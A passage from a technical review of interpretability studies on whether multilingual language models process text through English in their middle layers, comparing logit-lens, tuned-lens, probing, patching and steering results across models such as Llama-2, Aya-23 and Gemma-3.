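| Llama-2 | 2 trillion tokens, 89.7% English and 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2 plus 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese | mainly Japanese |

When LLM-jp did repetition and cloze tasks in Japanese, English was nearly absent from its middle layers. So a language model doesn't have to pass through English, even if it has learned as much English as Japanese.

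Many of the words took several tokens, so Zhong and colleagues multiplied the tokens' probabilities at each layer, which penalizes longer sequences. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a one-token word scores 0.5 and a two-token word scores 0.25. Comparisons between languages therefore depend partly on how the tokenizer splits the words.

The group also asked for answers in French and Chinese, which made up little or none of the two Japanese models' additional or original training text. LLM-jp's middle layers favoured English when the answer was to be in French and Japanese when it was to be in Chinese. The group conclude that a model with two strong languages uses the one more closely related to the target. They chose Japanese and Chinese words that are written differently, but their example pair for "principle", 原則 and 原则, still shares its first character, so part of the preference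 for Japanese may come from the script. Swallow was less regular. In translation, its middle layers had more Japanese when the target was French than when it was Chinese, which the group could not explain.

One example suggests that the bias can affect facts as well as words. The group asked in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. The answer is April, but Llama-2's middle layers favoured "nine", for September, when American schools usually start. The correct month appeared only in later layers. In Swallow, "nine" appeared in a single layer, and LLM-jp did not show the error. The researchers used a small set of such questions, so it is unclear how common the effect is. Llama-2 may also have favoured September because of how most English text describes schools, which would be a bias in its knowledge rather than in the language it uses for processing.

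Balanced multilingual training does not necessarily remove English from the intermediate layers. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) studied Aya-23-8B, which Cohere trained for 23 languages. When the model translated from English to Chinese, more languages became readable between layers 20 and 27 than in Llama-3.1-8B, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. English was still the strongest. In a version of Llama-2 adapted to Chinese, Chinese dominated most layers on the same task.

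English is the source language in this example, so the English word in the middle layers could be copied from the prompt. This is less of a concern in the full experiment, which covered 54 translation tasks in 13 languages. Aya-23's language probabilities differed significantly from Llama-3.1's for at least seven of the languages. The output language affected the probabilities of 12 languages, while the input language affected those of seven. This fits the view that the lens mostly shows the model preparing an answer.

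English was even more widespread in Aya-Expanse, a newer model family from the same developer. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) decoded text from each layer and identified its language with an automatic classifier. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions, English appeared in nearly all layers, while the target language was weakly present throughout and peaked near the end. In Llama-3.1 and Mistral-Nemo, target-language tokens emerged mainly in the last layers. The test used only six short questions in 21 languages, and a language classifier can be unreliable on the fragments that early layers produce.

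Models with similar middle layers can also write in different languages. The 2026 study *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* compared Swallow with CAT-Thinking, a model that reasons in Japanese, at the first token of their written reasoning. Their lens curves were similar in most layers, but in the last few, Swallow shifted toward English tokens and CAT-Thinking toward non-English ones.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

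Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that the shared space extends beyond languages to sums, code and pictures. Inputs with related meanings, whichever of these forms they take, would have similar hidden states in a region of the middle layers called the hub. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience that a central hub in the brain combines information from vision, hearing and other senses.

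The hypothesis has two parts that can be tested separately. First, the model should represent an input more like its counterpart in another form than like an unrelated input in that form. Second, if one kind of data dominated the training, representations in the shared space should decode into that kind of data. For a Chinese prompt in Llama-3, the logit lens should give the English version of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese one.

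Both predictions held for Llama-3 with ordinary text. Across 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, the model represented translations more similarly than mismatched sentences, especially in the middle layers. On 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia, the English version of the next word was more probable than the Chinese one from about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32. The artificial prompts alone therefore don't explain the English words in Wendler's experiments.

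Baichuan-2, a mostly Chinese model, showed the reverse of Llama-3. When it read English, its middle layers were closer to Chinese words. BLOOM, which has a more balanced training mix, had no clear language in its middle layers, and the words closest to its hidden states were mostly meaningless symbols. BLOOM still gave translations similar hidden states, so a model can evidently do this without those states being readable as English or any other language.

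Wu and colleagues then extended the tests to other kinds of input:

| Input | Finding in the middle layers |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | "5+3" resembles "five plus three", and also "two plus six", more than it resembles expressions with other values |
| Python code | after a comma in a list, the English word "and" is more probable than the next piece of code |
| Images | for patches of one colour, the closest word is that colour's English name more than 20% of the time in some layers |
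| Audio | sounds resemble their own text labels more than other labels |

The colour result is well above chance, because the right name has to be closer than every other word in the vocabulary. The image and audio tests used models trained to combine text with images or audio, so they do not show that a text-only model has such a hub for pictures.

The evidence for similar hidden states is stronger than the evidence that English anchors them. In arithmetic, the digit and the English number word had about the same probability until around layer 25, after which the digit dominated. In code, the middle layers favoured the names of function arguments, such as "end", over the values the programmer had written. But "end" is both an English word and part of Python's own documentation. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) tested seven programming languages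 and found that other programming languages, as well as English, contributed to the middle layers.

The group also steered models with vectors built from English words, which changed the models' answers about sums, colours and sounds in the expected direction. The models therefore use at least part of this shared space.

### Three methods on the same hidden states

Nearly all the evidence for English in the middle layers comes from the logit lens. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) asked whether other methods would find the same languages. They compared three ways of assigning a language to a hidden state, across up to 12 models and 27 languages.

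The first was the raw logit lens. The second was the tuned lens:

$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \,\text{norm}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)\big)$$

Here the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ are the correction for layer $l$. The group trained them on equal amounts of web text from each of the 27 languages.

The third method does not decode any words. It collects the hidden states that a layer produces for texts in each language and fits a Gaussian distribution, a cloud with a centre $\mu_\ell$ and a spread $\Sigma_\ell$, to each language's states. Together these form a Gaussian mixture. The probability that a new state belongs to language $\ell$ is then

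$$q(\ell \mid h) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_k \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a language's cloud at the point $h$. This method depends on where the state lies, and the lenses depend on what the output step makes of it.

Bayazit and colleagues first repeated the word tasks with the raw lens on three models of similar size. They ranked the models by accuracy on a multilingual question-answering benchmark, where Llama-2-7B scored 27.7%, Aya-23-8B 40.1% and the Swiss model Apertus-8B 53.1%. In translations where English was neither the source nor the target, Llama-2 still gave English words a high probability across many layers. The effect was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, where the probability of target-language words rose earlier. The Llama-2 result confirms the original finding for that model and rules out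 that it just copied the English from the prompt.

The methods gave different results on open-ended text. The group took exam-style questions in ten non-English languages and read the hidden states halfway through each question. For the lenses, they generated short continuations from each layer and used a classifier to identify their language. In the later layers, the raw lens gave much more probability to English than the Gaussian mixture did, while the tuned lens and the mixture both favoured the language of the question. The gap was widest between 50% and 75% of the network's depth, and in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. For Apertus, both the raw lens and the mixture gave little probability to English in the late layers.

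The layer-by-layer results from the Gaussian mixture also depend on the model:

| Model | When the Gaussian mixture assigns a language other than the question's |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 | sometimes English, sometimes another language |
| Aya-23 | English in many cases, but only for a limited range of layers |
| Apertus | almost always a language other than English |

The mixture can therefore still show an English signal, as it does in Aya-23, where it shows a temporary shift toward English without decoding any words. In Apertus, another language can score higher than English, so a low English score does not mean that the state keeps the language of the question.

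Most of these differences come from the choice of model and method. The subject of the questions, the set of candidate languages, and instruction tuning (later training that teaches a model to follow requests) each had only a modest effect. In the two models with available checkpoints from throughout training, the raw lens and the mixture seldom indicated the same language at any stage.

### How one hidden state can be French and English

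The methods can give different results without any of them being wrong, as a small example shows. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. The first depends mostly on language, and the second on how strongly the state represents the concept of a flower. States for French texts about flowers are centred on (2, 3), and those for English texts about flowers on (−2, 3). The output vectors are (0, 2) for "flower" and (1, 1) for "fleur".

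The state $h = (1, 3)$ is at a distance of 1 from the French centre and 3 from the English one. If both clouds are round with a standard deviation of 1, the Gaussian mixture compares $e^{-1/2}$ with $e^{-9/2}$ and assigns the state to French with a probability of 98%.

The logit lens instead multiplies the state by the output vectors (leaving out normalization):

$$\text{flower: } 1 \cdot 0 + 3 \cdot 2 = 6 \qquad \text{fleur: } 1 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 1 = 4$$

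If these are the only two words, the softmax gives "flower" a probability of 88%. The state is in the French cluster, but the English word responds more strongly to the concept, much as in the sphere Wendler's group describes.

A tuned lens might learn to multiply the first number by four, because that helps predict French words after French text and English words after English text. The corrected state is (4, 3), so "flower" still scores 6, but "fleur" now scores 7 and gets a probability of 73%.

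| Method | Result for the state (1, 3) |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | French, 98% |
| Raw logit lens | "flower", 88% |
| Tuned lens | "fleur", 73% |

The three results concern different things: which texts produce similar states, which word the output step would choose if applied at the current layer, and which word it will probably choose after the last layer. None of them identifies a language in which the model is working.

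### The case for and against each method

The raw lens uses only the model's own output step, so nobody has trained it to find English or to hide it. The word tasks also have known answers, so researchers can check that the English word has the right meaning. A random preference for English tokens would not rank "flower" first for "fleur" and "snow" first for "neige".

The method's weakness is that its output step was trained only on final hidden states, so in middle layers it favours words it can decode easily. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that the method's readings can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, and treats them as signs of what can be decoded, not as direct evidence of causes.

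One possible source of bias is the length of the output vectors. A token's score, or logit, is a product of two lengths and a cosine:

$$\text{logit}_t = \lVert h\rVert \, \lVert u_t\rVert \, \cos(h, u_t)$$

If a token's output vector points in roughly the right direction, a longer vector gives the token a higher score. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, identified the tokens with the longest 5% of output vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, 5.95% of Latin-script tokens were in this group, compared with 4.38% of Chinese and Japanese tokens and 1.34% of tokens from other scripts. In Qwen3-8B, the share was highest for Chinese and Japanese tokens, at 10.74%, and was only 0.14% for tokens from those other scripts.

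The researchers studied words in the final output, but the raw lens uses the same vectors, so it probably has the same bias. If two words have the same cosine but one has a vector 15% longer, its logit is 23 when the other's is 20, which makes it about 20 times as likely. The bias could help explain why English words score higher than Hindi words in a lens reading. It is a less likely explanation for English scoring higher than French, which uses the same script, or Chinese, which also has many long vectors.

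The tuned lens corrects for the mismatch between middle and final layers, but Wendler's group avoided it because the correction could hide the English they were looking for. The shift toward the question's language in the newer comparison is consistent with their concern but does not prove it, because the tuned lens would give the same result if the raw lens had been wrong about English.

In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed directly that the language of a lens's readings can come from the lens itself. They used the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic describes as finding, for each word, the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say it at some later point. Like the tuned lens, it must be fitted on sample text. They fitted one version on English and another on Chinese, then applied both to the same hidden states.

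On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom, the lens fitted on English text gave "London" at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, while the lens fitted on Chinese text gave 伦敦, the Chinese name for the city. In Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on 64% to 100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language differed on only 1% to 10%. English words from a lens fitted on English are therefore weak evidence of English processing unless a lens fitted on another language gives them too.

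He and colleagues also looked for what the conflicting words had in common. They broke each output vector into a few components shared by many tokens, and identified the component that contributed most to each lens's top word. When the English and Chinese lenses produced different words, this component was the same in 44% of cases for Qwen and about 60% for Ministral. For "London" and 伦敦, one component dominated both scores, as one would expect if the hidden state represents the city in a form that either word can express. Where the main components differed, the two lenses may also have picked up different information.

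The Gaussian mixture avoids the output step but has its own bias. It is trained on hidden states labelled by input language, so any lasting trace of that language helps it assign the same label. The trace could be the script or the way the tokenizer splits the text. A hidden state from French input can keep such a trace while mostly representing meaning, and the mixture would still label it French. Its result is better evidence of how much of the input language remains than of how the model processes meaning.

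A related problem is that comparing languages only with English cannot show that English is at the centre. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that in the reasoning model R1-Qwen-32B, high-resource languages had hidden states more similar to English than low-resource ones did, and took this as a sign of a reasoning process centred on English. But high-resource languages might be just as similar to one another. Showing that English is at the centre would require comparing every pair of languages and finding that English is closest to the others on average.

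Bayazit and colleagues do not judge which method is best, because a hidden state has no known true language to test them against. They also do not change hidden states to see which method's reading predicts the effect on the model's output.

### What "thinks in English" can mean

In its narrowest sense, the phrase means that the raw logit lens gives the English word more probability than the target word in the middle layers. This is well established for Llama-2 across several tasks, languages and model sizes, and it also holds for Llama-3 on ordinary Chinese text. The effect is much weaker in Apertus. In LLM-jp, the favoured language depends on the target, and in Baichuan-2 it is Chinese. It is more accurate to say that the middle layers of many models are easiest to read in the language that dominated their training.

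None of these studies shows that a model literally translates its input into English sentences and reasons with those. The word tasks reveal only one upcoming word at one position, and most of the hidden state there has little to do with choosing the next token. BLOOM represents translations similarly, but those representations can't be read as words in any language, and a single state in Qwen can be read as "London" or 伦敦. A shared representation of meaning, often closest to English words, explains these results better than an internal translation does.

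The phrase can also mean that English influences the answer through the facts and associations that a model learned from English text. Llama-2's preference for September may be an example. This influence doesn't require readable English words, and finding such words with a lens does not prove it. Changing the hidden states gives more direct evidence. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) copied states between translation prompts in the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B. They found that a signal to write in English took effect at layers 15 and 16, whatever the sentence was about. The sentence's content followed at layer 17, and a specific other language only at layer 24.

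## Swapping activations to test whether meaning is shared

Wu and colleagues point out that the similarity between a model's hidden states for translations could be a by-product of training that never affects the output. Only an intervention can test whether the model uses what those states share. If a model uses a shared representation of "book", researchers should be able to copy it from a German prompt into a French one and get an answer about a book in whatever language the French prompt requires.

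### Copying states between translation prompts

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran this test on the 32-layer Llama-2-7B in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. In their main example, the donor prompt lists five German words with their Italian translations, followed by the German word for "book", which the model has to translate into Italian. The receiving prompt has the same format, but the model has to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Both prompts end with an opening quotation mark, after which the model has to produce its answer.

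The group first copied the hidden state at that quotation mark from the donor prompt into the receiving prompt, one layer at a time. Over 200 pairs of prompts, the answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the copied state | Answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | lemon | Chinese |
| 12–16 | limone | lemon | Italian |
| 17–31 | libro | book | Italian |

Between layers 12 and 16, the state at the quotation mark already specifies Italian but not the concept, which the model still has to get from the word "lemon" earlier in the prompt. Swapping the state at these layers can therefore change the language without changing the concept. Before layer 12, the state seems only to mark where the translation belongs, since copying it from a prompt with the same format but random words and languages did not harm the translation. The "limone" stage was weaker in Llama 3, Mistral and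 Qwen 1.5, which suggests that language and concept enter the state at overlapping layers.

To change only the concept, the group moved the patch to the word itself. They replaced the states at the last token of the French word for "lemon" with those of the German word for "book", from a chosen layer through the end of the network. If the replacement began at any layer from 0 to 15, the model gave a high probability to 书, the Chinese word for "book". By later layers, the state at the quotation mark already contained the original concept.

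### Averaging a concept over several languages

A change of concept without a change of language fits a shared representation, but it also fits separate German and French ones. The model might recognize the inserted state as German and apply something like a German–Chinese dictionary. Dumas and colleagues distinguished the two by averaging. Suppose the state for "book" in language $\ell_i$ is the sum of a concept part and a language part, $h_i = z_{\text{book}} + z_{\ell_i}$. The average over $k$ languages is then

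$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i = z_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging activations for the same concept across languages preserves the concept but blurs the information specific to each language. If each language had its own representation of a book, the average would be a mixture that the model could not translate.

When the group averaged states from prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian input words, the probability of 书 rose. They compare this to a majority vote, in which combining languages corrects errors from individual ones. Averaging over different example words within a single language pair did not produce this gain. Averaging over languages also improved results in five other models, including Llama-2-70B and Aya-23-8B.

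This version of the test has a flaw, because a fifth of the average came from the Chinese word that the model had to write. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) avoided this by excluding English and both languages of the receiving prompt from their donor prompts. They tested EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. For most language pairs, the averaged states still gave translations at least as accurate as the model's ordinary ones.

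Körner's group also checked outputs by hand and found that some of the gains came from resolving ambiguous words rather than from better translation. Without a patch, the model translates the French "femme" as "woman" where the dataset expects "wife", and copies "coin" instead of translating it as "corner". Patching in an average over other languages can settle which sense is meant, because their words are rarely ambiguous in the same way.

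The averaging result is strong evidence against a separate dictionary for each pair of languages, but it is less decisive about an English pivot. If the model converted every foreign word into an English-based representation by the middle layers, the donor states would already agree, and their average would work just as well. Leaving English out of the donor prompts does not rule this out, because the conversion would happen inside the model. The result does count against a later pivot, in which the model translates into English from states that are still specific to German or Russian, because an average of five languages would not resemble the states that step translates.

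The averaged states also work outside translation. When Dumas's group inserted them into prompts for a dictionary definition, the model's definitions were about as close to the reference definitions as those from ordinary prompts, or closer. The states therefore contain enough information to describe a concept, not just name it.

Some of this agreement could arise without training on several languages together. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) took hidden states from an English-only model, rotated them with a transformation fitted on parallel sentences, and inserted them into a separate German-only model. On prompts about capital cities, this usually changed the German model's answer to the English model's. The patches within Llama-2 needed no rotation, so concepts in different languages within one model share the same coordinates as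 well as the same relative arrangement.

### Steering with English and other languages

Schut and colleagues tested more directly for an English bias by comparing steering vectors from different languages. They chose 72 words and collected sentences containing each one in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. To compute a topic vector, they subtracted the average hidden state of contrasting sentences from that of sentences containing the word. They then added this vector to a model's hidden states as it continued an open-ended prompt, along with a second vector that encouraged the desired output language. They counted steering as successful if the model used the target word in coherent text.

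English vectors generally worked best in the four models tested, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing. Schut's group argue that vectors from all languages would work about equally well if the concept space were universal, so the models must choose these words in a space centred on English.

Another possible explanation for the result is that English vectors are cleaner estimates of a shared direction, because the models learned from more English and tokenizers split English words less. Topic vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so they mostly point the same way. In Llama-3.1-70B, words in the dataset average 1.39 tokens in English and 1.80 to 2.12 in the other languages. Comparing English vectors with an average over several other languages would help separate the explanations, since averaging also removes noise.

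On a simpler task, steering the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text in Llama-3, Wu and colleagues found that English worked about as well as the text's own language. They steered with the difference between the model's activations for "good" and "bad", using either the English words or their equivalents in the language of the text.

The English bias that Schut's group describe also depends on the type of word. When Llama-3.1-70B continues a French sentence about a boat, the logit lens shows English words for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun) before the French ones, but no English equivalents for the function words "du" and "le". The group had each model write 720 sentences and searched its layers for an English equivalent of every word. Nouns and verbs often had one, but in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B, prepositions, determiners and conjunctions seldom did.

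The overall share also varied by model. For Mandarin, it was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four. The evidence for a difference between content and function words comes only from the lens, because the steering experiments used mostly content words. That difference may also be partly an artefact, since a word such as "du" has no single English equivalent.

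In another experiment, Schut's group blended the hidden states from the same question in two languages, such as a question about the capital of Canada in Dutch and English. Accuracy generally fell between the accuracies for the two languages alone, which suggests that the models represent the fact compatibly in both. The models were most likely to answer in English.

### Antonyms in Claude 3.5 Haiku

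English also appears as a default output language in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a second network to break the model's activity into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one recognizable thing. They then mapped how the features influence one another and the answer.

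The features for smallness, antonyms and largeness respond in many languages. The language-specific features detect an opening quotation mark in a particular language or help produce the answer in that language. Of 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified maps. The researchers had already classed these groups as multilingual, so neither figure measures the share of all the model's features that the languages have in common.

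To test the map, they replaced one part at a time:

| Replacement | Position and depth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| antonym features by synonym features | last token, middle layers | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| "small" features by "hot" features | the word "small", early features | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| one language's features by another's | last token, first few layers | the same answer in the new language |

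The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, so the three languages can use the same components. But the synonym features needed six times their normal activation, though they began to take effect at about four times. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they normally contribute.

English still has a special role in this circuit. The multilingual features for "large" often act more strongly on the English output words than on the French or Chinese ones, which depend more on language-specific features. The researchers describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output.

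To test whether languages share features beyond short prompts, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" compares the features active in paragraphs and their translations. It divides the number of features active in both texts by the number active in either, and uses unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Overlap was low at the start and end of the network and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and the difference was especially large when Chinese was paired with English or French.

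Short texts may understate this overlap, which grew with text length in preliminary work by Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) in *Circuits Updates*. The last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences did, while the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs shared fewer. Accidental activations that build up in longer texts would not produce this contrast, so they think the model forms a fuller representation as it reads more context.

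### Output language before content

Qian and Scherrer used translations of whole sentences to find that a signal to write in English comes before the content. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but poorly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the state at the last token, the colon after the target language's name, from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time.

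Donor states could improve the output by supplying the sentence's content or just by signaling the model to write in English. As a control, the researchers also used donor states from a different sentence, which can supply the language but not the right content. The table shows the gain in Gemma-3-4B when the donor run translates into English, measured in chrF++, which scores overlap with the correct English translation from 0 to 100.

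| Layer | Gain with the same sentence | Gain with a different sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 17 | 36.1 | 31.8 |

At layer 16, copying the state from the wrong sentence worked exactly as well as copying it from the right one, so the copied state supplied a signal to write in English but no usable content. Adding a single vector, the average difference between successful and failing runs, had nearly the same effect. A reading-comprehension test with four answer options showed more clearly that content arrives at layer 17. Accuracy with states copied from the same question was 22% at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with states from other questions never rose much above chance.

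When the donor run translated into a language other than English, the switch occurred less often than with English and mostly at layers 22 to 24. At most 44% of outputs changed from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Nynorsk (a written form of Norwegian) to Swedish, and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. High-resource languages in Latin script were the exception and switched about as early as English.

The logit lens shows a similar order without any intervention. For translation from English to Nynorsk, Latin-script tokens have a total probability of about 0.50 up to layer 15, 0.81 at layer 17 and 0.94 at layer 19. For translation into Russian, the total for Cyrillic tokens stays at or below 0.10 through layer 23, then reaches 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33.

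English function words also appear in the intermediate layers when the model translates into Nynorsk. Their total probability is 0.47 at layer 22 and falls to 0.03 by layer 33. This seems to conflict with the finding by Schut's group that function words rarely pass through English, but the lens was applied only to the start of the translation, and the English source text might favour English words.

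Two other models had the same order at different depths:

| Model | Layers | English | Content | Related non-English languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama, the switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13, and the donor sentence already makes a small difference at layer 13, so the two stages are less distinct.

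These results split the English phase of the three-phase picture from the Llama-2 experiments in two. The model first defaults to English, or more broadly to a high-resource language in Latin script, regardless of the sentence. The content appears a layer later, and other scripts and closely related languages appear later still. English words in the middle layers may therefore be probable partly because of this default, and not only because the concepts lie close to English.

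The order seems to contradict the first experiment by Dumas and colleagues, where the output language came before the concept. But their donor prompts asked for Italian, which is also a high-resource language in Latin script, so an early switch from Chinese to Italian fits the newer results. Repeating the experiment with Chinese as the donor's output language would test whether the order depends on the script.

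A late switch also does not prove that the model chooses the language late. After a patch at layer 16, later layers can still attend to the target language's name earlier in the prompt and restore the original choice. Only a patch made after those layers would last. Qian and Scherrer likewise warn that other token positions may hold information that their patches miss.

The early English signal was also hard to find with sparse autoencoders, networks that express each hidden state as a combination of a few features. When Qian and Scherrer copied whole states at the layer where the switch begins, 76% to 97% of Gemma's outputs were in English. When they changed the language features instead, the share stayed at 0% to 5%. A circuit map built only from features could therefore miss part of a model's English default.

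### What success and failure of a patch can establish

Many of these interventions create states that the model would never produce by itself, such as the exact average of states from five languages, or synonym features activated at six times their usual strength. A sensible answer shows that the later layers can use such a state, but not that they normally receive anything like it. Copying an unaltered state from another prompt is less artificial, though the state still conflicts with the rest of the prompt.

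The choice of words also makes the experiments more likely to succeed. Dumas's group used simple words for things people can picture, and they note that concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods), might behave differently. Körner's group used a wider range of 398 concepts, but these were also all nouns. They required the whole word to be correct, because scoring only the first token can fail to distinguish "organ" from "organizer".

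Success rates can be much lower in other models. *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used concept patching to compare training methods for bilingual models. With ordinary training, the patched concept appeared in 39.8% of translations from Japanese to English but only 18.6% from English to Japanese. The rates were 37.3% from Bengali to English and 5.4% from English to Bengali. These are averages over starting layers 0 to 14, and patching worked only when it began early, so the rates for the best starting layers must have been higher.

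The gap between directions could mean that the models' concepts are closer to English, or that the models are poor at writing Japanese and Bengali. Körner and colleagues point out that a patch succeeds only if the donor languages share a representation of the concept and the output language can express it. Researchers can't tell from a failure alone which condition was missing, so they also need to check whether the model can translate the same word without a patch.

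## Romanized text and the Latin script inside the model

Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, writing "phool" instead of फूल. A model might form the same internal representation when it reads "phool" as when it reads फूल. It might also represent pieces of "phool" in its middle or late layers before it writes फूल. These two behaviors are easy to confuse, but a model could show either one without the other.

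Qian and Scherrer found that Gemma-3-4B defaults to Latin script until late in the network, even when it has to write Russian. The Latin-script text could be English words or the target word spelled in Latin letters.

### Latin fragments before native output

*RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to models writing words in non-Latin scripts. In one example, Llama-2-7B translates the French "porte" (door) into Hindi as दरवाज़ा, or "darwaza" in Latin letters. Between layers 20 and 29 of 32, the lens intermittently shows pieces such as "w", "aza" and "j" before the matching Hindi characters appear. The paper calls this latent romanization.

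To measure how common it is, they defined the latent fraction of a layer $l$:

$$F_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{w} \frac{k_{w,l}}{T_w}$$

Here $N$ is the number of test words, $T_w$ is the number of tokens the model uses to write word $w$, and $k_{w,l}$ is the number of those tokens at which the lens gives some piece of the romanized word a probability above 0.1. A four-token word with a romanized piece at one token scores 0.25. The group excluded words whose romanized pieces overlap with the English word, such as "rassi", which shares its first letter with "rope".

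The experiments used Gemma-2 9B, Llama-2 7B and 13B, and Mistral-7B on translation, repetition and fill-in-the-blank tasks. The languages were Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Georgian and Chinese. Romanized pieces appeared in roughly the last six or seven layers for every language except Chinese. Individual examples in Greek, Ukrainian, Amharic, Hebrew and Arabic looked similar.

The effect is real but inconsistent. When Gemma-2 9B translated from English, the latent fraction in most languages was at most about 0.01 for the first token of a word and at most about 0.2 for the last. Saji and colleagues suggest that the model has more to compute at the first token. At the last token, it may reach an answer in an earlier layer and represent it in Latin letters until the final layers produce the native script. Competition from English could also contribute, because "door" can represent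 the whole concept at the first token, but no English token corresponds to the second half of दरवाज़ा.

The group attributes the Chinese exception to the script, whose characters do not spell out sounds, and to the large amount of Chinese training text. The number of tokens may matter too. In most languages, latent romanization is rare at a word's first token, and many common Chinese words have only one token.

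In the same study, the models translated French words into Indian languages, in either native or romanized script. In the 42-layer Gemma-2 9B, native-script tokens began to appear at layer 40, and romanized ones one or two layers earlier. Llama-2-13B showed the same difference. The scoring may explain some of this difference. It adds up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word, and vocabularies usually contain more such tokens in Latin letters than in Malayalam or Tamil script.

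### Transliteration from Malayalam into five scripts

When a model translates, English words appear in its middle layers and make romanized pieces harder to isolate. *The Latin Substrate* therefore uses transliteration, which rewrites a word in another script without changing the language. When Llama-2-13B rewrites the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the lens shows "ka", "adu" and "va", the pieces of "kaduva", in the upper half of the network. Neither the Malayalam word nor the correct answer contains Latin letters, so the model cannot be copying these pieces from the word it reads.

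The researchers measured the latent fraction for about 130 Malayalam words in the last ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, counting a romanized piece only if it was the top prediction. Such pieces appeared for all five target scripts: Arabic, Cyrillic, Devanagari, Greek and Telugu. The pattern also held in Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-2-13B and two sizes of Aya-Expanse, and when Greek was the source language.

The latent fractions were consistently higher than those in RomanLens. The task probably explains some of the difference, because transliteration depends on how a word sounds and models are trained on a lot of text that spells foreign words in Latin letters.

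### Could the vocabulary explain the fragments?

A simpler explanation is that Latin fragments appear because the vocabulary covers them better. The logit lens can show only tokens in the vocabulary. If a hidden state represents the sound "adu", a Latin token may match it exactly, while the Devanagari equivalent may take several tokens. Llama-3's tokenizer splits Devanagari characters into bytes, which makes lens readings in that script hard to interpret. Some Latin-script tokens also have long output vectors, which can raise their lens scores.

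The Chinese exception fits this explanation well, since whole-word tokens leave the lens with less need of Latin substitutes.

But vocabulary coverage can't explain why the correct fragments, "ka", "adu" and "va", appear in the correct order, because it would produce only a general preference for Latin tokens. The hidden states must contain information about the word's sound or its Latin spelling. The lens cannot show which, just as it cannot show whether "flower" is an English word in the model or only the nearest label for a concept.

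Saji and colleagues describe romanization as a bridge between concepts and native-script output. To establish that, researchers would have to remove the romanized information and check whether the model can still write the native word. They could also train two models on the same text, giving only one of them whole-word tokens for the native script. If latent romanization disappeared in the model with whole-word tokens, the vocabulary would be the likely cause.

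### Changing the output script

*The Latin Substrate* also reports interventions, but these test how a model chooses a script, not whether it romanizes words first. The researchers began by comparing Hindi and Arabic sentences with their romanized versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average hidden states of the two scripts became less similar with depth, and a linear probe could separate them almost perfectly only in the later layers.

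The probe's poor accuracy in the early layers is surprising, because the two versions have almost no tokens in common and a good probe should distinguish them at the input. In Aya-Expanse the probe was accurate at most layers, which the researchers attributed to overfitting. The falling similarity is therefore better evidence than the probe that the representations of the two scripts diverge in later layers.

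They next steered the model with the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

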